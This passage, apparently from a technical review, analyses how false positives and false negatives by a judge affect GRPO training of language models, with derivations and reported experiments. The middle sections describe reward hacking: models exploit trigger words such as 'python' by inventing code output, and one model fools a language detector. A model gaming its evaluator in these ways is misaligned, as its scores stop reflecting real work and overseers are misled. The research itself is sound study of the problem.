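wrong answers: −J × (1 − p) / σ

The gap between them is J/σ. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. One factor of p × (1 − p) is there because the model learns from the contrast between correct and wrong answers and needs both. The other is there because a model that nearly always gives the same kind of answer changes little in response to a given adjustment.

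Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers tends to rise or fall. Wrong answers become rarer when J is positive and come to dominate when it is negative. When J is 0, their share only drifts at random.

With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the gap in advantage is 1.41 if half the model's answers are wrong, compared with 2 for a perfect judge, so the model learns about 70% as fast. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect the rate of learning but not its "fate", and that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. (One of their formulas has this ratio upside down, but the example is right.)

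The slowdown is worse late in training. With a perfect judge, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as many total steps. If the judge sometimes marks correct answers wrong, the share falls in proportion to 1/t, and the same cut takes ten times as many.

The derivation assumes random errors, small updates and large groups of fresh answers, and it treats each question separately. The model must already get the question right occasionally, because the equation gives no change when every answer is wrong (p = 1). If the error rates drift during training, the equation still gives the direction of change at each moment, based on the current J rather than the original one.

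Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran tests on each program and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 other problems on the first attempt. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
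| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

Training clearly changes direction at J = 0, but the judge's errors may affect more than its speed. The models trained with noisy judges were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have caught up.

Of the two judges with a J of 0.3, the strict one, which failed 70% of correct answers, did better than the lenient one, which passed 70% of wrong answers. The early rates of learning fit this result better than the late rates, which Rad and colleagues link to it but which favour the lenient judge. On a question that the model gets wrong 87% of the time, the strict judge passes only 4% of answers, so σ is small and J/σ is 1.55, compared with 0.68 for the lenient judge. With groups of eight, as in the experiment, the difference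 is smaller (about 0.75 against 0.60), because most of the strict judge's groups contain no passes.

### How much random error can training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that the answer depends on how the errors are grouped. They trained models to write short Python programs and flipped the test results either for single answers or for a question's whole group of answers. With 10% flips of either kind J is 0.8, but whole-group flips did less damage. Qwen3 8B reached a final score of 0.883 with whole-group flips and 0.863 with single-answer flips, compared with 0.884 without errors. (The score is roughly the share of tests passed, and it was 0.487 before training.)

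Flipping every verdict in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability ε, the average advantage is 1 − 2ε times the correct one. At a flip rate of 20%, it keeps the correct sign and 60% of its size. Flipping single verdicts adds more noise because the advantages are normalised. If all eight answers in a group are correct and the judge wrongly fails one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and becomes less likely. If the judge wrongly fails all eight, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change.

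With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B stayed within about 1 percentage point of the error-free score at flip rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but did substantially worse at 40%. These estimates are uncertain, and the loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studied noisy rewards in training for reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.85% without errors. It didn't learn at 50%, where J is 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

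Tolerance for corrupted labels depends on the subject as well as the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted. Llama did worse once 50% were corrupted, and so did Qwen on graph problems. The 70% figure doesn't imply a negative J, because a wrong answer key doesn't reverse the verdicts. It fails nearly every answer to the question, correct or not, so the model loses information but is seldom rewarded for a mistake.

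*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses in some cases. On grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-1B scored 65.7% when trained without judge errors and 35.0% with an FPR of 0.4 and an FNR of 0.5. On a harder set, with an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.4, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 percentage points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2.

These losses are consistent with the theory, which describes where training ends if it continues indefinitely and nothing limits how far the model changes. El Mansouri and colleagues stopped after ten passes through the data, so models that learned slowly ended with lower accuracy. They also used a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, training settles at the point where the added penalty for moving further would cancel the added reward. A smaller J moves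 this point closer to the original behaviour, and longer training doesn't change it.

The effect is easiest to calculate for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and a model starts with 10% correct answers, it settles above 99.9% with a perfect judge (J = 1) but at about 45% if J is 0.2.

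But El Mansouri and colleagues set β to only 0.01. By the same formula, training against even a judge with a J of 0.1 would raise a model from 1% correct answers to more than 99%. The penalty therefore probably explains little of the 30-point loss, and the limited training time explains more. They also turned off *clipping*, which limits how much one update can change an answer's probability, and this likely added to the loss. In a shorter test, restoring a standard form of clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 to 7 points.

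### Why errors stop averaging out

Random errors average out because nothing the model does makes them more or less likely. If errors depend on some feature of the answer, the model can change how often they occur by changing that feature.

Suppose a judge passes every correct answer, and passes a wrong one only if it contains a certain phrase. At first, 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase, so J is 0.99. On a question the model can't solve, only answers with the phrase pass, so GRPO makes the phrase more likely. The phrase works on every other question too, whereas the model has to learn separately how to solve each kind of problem. As the phrase spreads, the FPR rises toward 1 and J falls toward 0. Once every answer contains the phrase, every answer passes and learning stops.

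The same problem arose for the writer who sent more and more ghost stories because the editor's notes on them were too favorable. An average over the first batch of answers is a poor measure of the judge, because training moves the model toward answers the judge gets wrong.

### Planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to a perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% of such problems right, respectively. The table shows their accuracy on new problems after training.

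| Errors in the judge | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes every answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes every answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

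Systematic false negatives did little harm here because the models learned to avoid them. Even when the judge marked every English answer wrong, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy kept rising. OLMo instead learned to fool the language detector. But a model can't avoid false negatives that cover a whole subject, so it learns nothing about that subject.

Systematic false positives were much more damaging, though the damage from each of the two trigger words depended on what else the model changed when it used the word. With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then did the calculation, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote computer code and invented the output. The judge accepted the invented answers, so the model unlearned how to do the arithmetic.

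Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect judge. They trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers. Common triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually made accuracy level off early, while common ones with a negative conditional advantage made it collapse. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the model could exploit them. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. But "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start, and accuracy fell to 2%, while "let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and accuracy reached 89%.

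A judge that makes fewer errors can produce a less accurate model. When the judge accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct number, accuracy levelled off. When it accepted only those on one side, the judge made fewer errors at first, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. The one-sided errors probably taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Whether a model exploits an error also depends on the model and on how reliably the error occurs. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger had no effect on it. When the word triggered a false pass only half the time, the original two models stopped exploiting it, perhaps because they could pass more often by calculating correctly.

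Using a perfect judge at every tenth step was enough to turn most early plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The imperfect judge then passed everything, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect judge.

### Real judges

Real judges also make systematic errors. As described earlier, some answer checkers reject unfamiliar formats, and some language models used as judges accept stock phrases. Code tests can also pass programs that fail in cases the tests don't cover.

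Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one experiment, 5 of 10 training runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly after the model found a type of response that the judge wrongly passed. In another, the model didn't learn to exploit incomplete tests, which inflated the training reward but barely affected accuracy on a better set of tests. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

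Error rates measured before training can also become outdated. The share of wrong answers that one judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the answers came from stronger models. This comparison used different models rather than one model in training, so it suggests a risk but doesn't show how quickly a judge's accuracy falls during a run.

Plesner and colleagues compared two language models as judges of Python programs. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and 0.900 with real tests. Each judge had only one run, and the judges differed in how often they erred and in how they erred, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

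### Correcting for known error rates

If an investigator knows the error rates, a *backward correction* replaces each reward r with

(r − FPR) / J,

which is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to a single verdict. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, a pass becomes 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.29. The average is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as it would be without errors.

In GRPO, the correction changes nothing by itself, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation without errors. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. If the error rates are the same for all questions, this amounts to strengthening the reward relative to the KL penalty.

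The correction raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on the grade-school problems from 62.2% to 68.3% with simulated errors at rates of 0.3 and 0.4, compared with 74.3% without errors. El Mansouri and colleagues also used real reward models as judges and estimated their error rates from a fifth of the training questions. Using these estimates with Dr. GRPO, the correction gained 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 in programming.

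Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. In one comparison, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards but kept GRPO's ordinary normalisation. By their derivation, this combination leaves the advantages unchanged, yet accuracy fell by 3.65 points with one reward model and rose by 0.76 with another. These differences suggest how much two equivalent runs can vary.

Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, also derive a backward correction, along with a *forward correction* that needs only the FNR. One way to build such a correction is to give each pass a weight of FNR and each fail a weight of −(1 − FNR). The average weight is then

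correct answers: (1 − FNR) × FNR − FNR × (1 − FNR) = 0

wrong answers: FPR × FNR − (1 − FPR) × (1 − FNR) = −J.

On average, the updates leave correct answers alone and make wrong ones less likely, which is the right direction whenever J is positive.

Gupta and Joshi report that the judge's false negative rate can be estimated during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small language model. When the judge's false negatives depended on format, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real judges, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

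Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, violated this assumption by replacing answer keys with the model's own wrong answers. On these questions, the judge fails correct answers and passes a mistake that the model is likely to make, so J is negative there even if it is positive overall. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average loss across five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 with 100%. Only rechecking the labels helped. The forward correction failed even with the true noise rates, because an average rate doesn't identify which questions have the wrong key.

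Earlier work suggested that even "100% incorrect" answers lowered performance by only about 5%. In a post about Zhu and Kang's work, the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) attributes this small drop to correct answers among the supposedly wrong ones. Such contamination is easy to introduce by accident. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which 16.4% of labels built from a model's "wrong" answers were actually correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

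### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. J is 0 for random rewards, so the theory predicts no improvement. But Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

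Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. Random rewards raise the probability of each answer as often as they lower it, but clipping can keep these changes from cancelling out, so that training favors what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, which helps it with mathematics, so reinforcing this habit could raise its accuracy without any information from the judge.

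Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This is strong evidence that memorization inflates the MATH-500 results, though it doesn't show how training on random rewards leads the model to recall what it memorized.

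A third group of researchers argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains from random rewards, and that the strength of the model matters instead. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen can't explain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly argues that uninformative rewards help only when a model is already good at the type of task. These rewards did not help Llama-3.1-8B with mathematics, and they did not help either Llama or Qwen with hard logic problems. But contamination could produce much the same pattern if Qwen had seen the mathematics questions and not the logic problems. The studies also used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute remains open.

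Whichever explanation is right, an improvement in accuracy is weak evidence that the judge is informative. Random verdicts contain no information about correctness, so the 21.4 points gained with them must have come from the model and the training procedure. The 7.7 points that correct rewards added to that are a fairer measure of their contribution. Gupta and Joshi recommend using random rewards as a baseline and testing several model families on questions published after the models' training data.

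A failed run is weak evidence too, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with a J of 0.4. A more direct test is to measure the judge's error rates against trusted labels on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.
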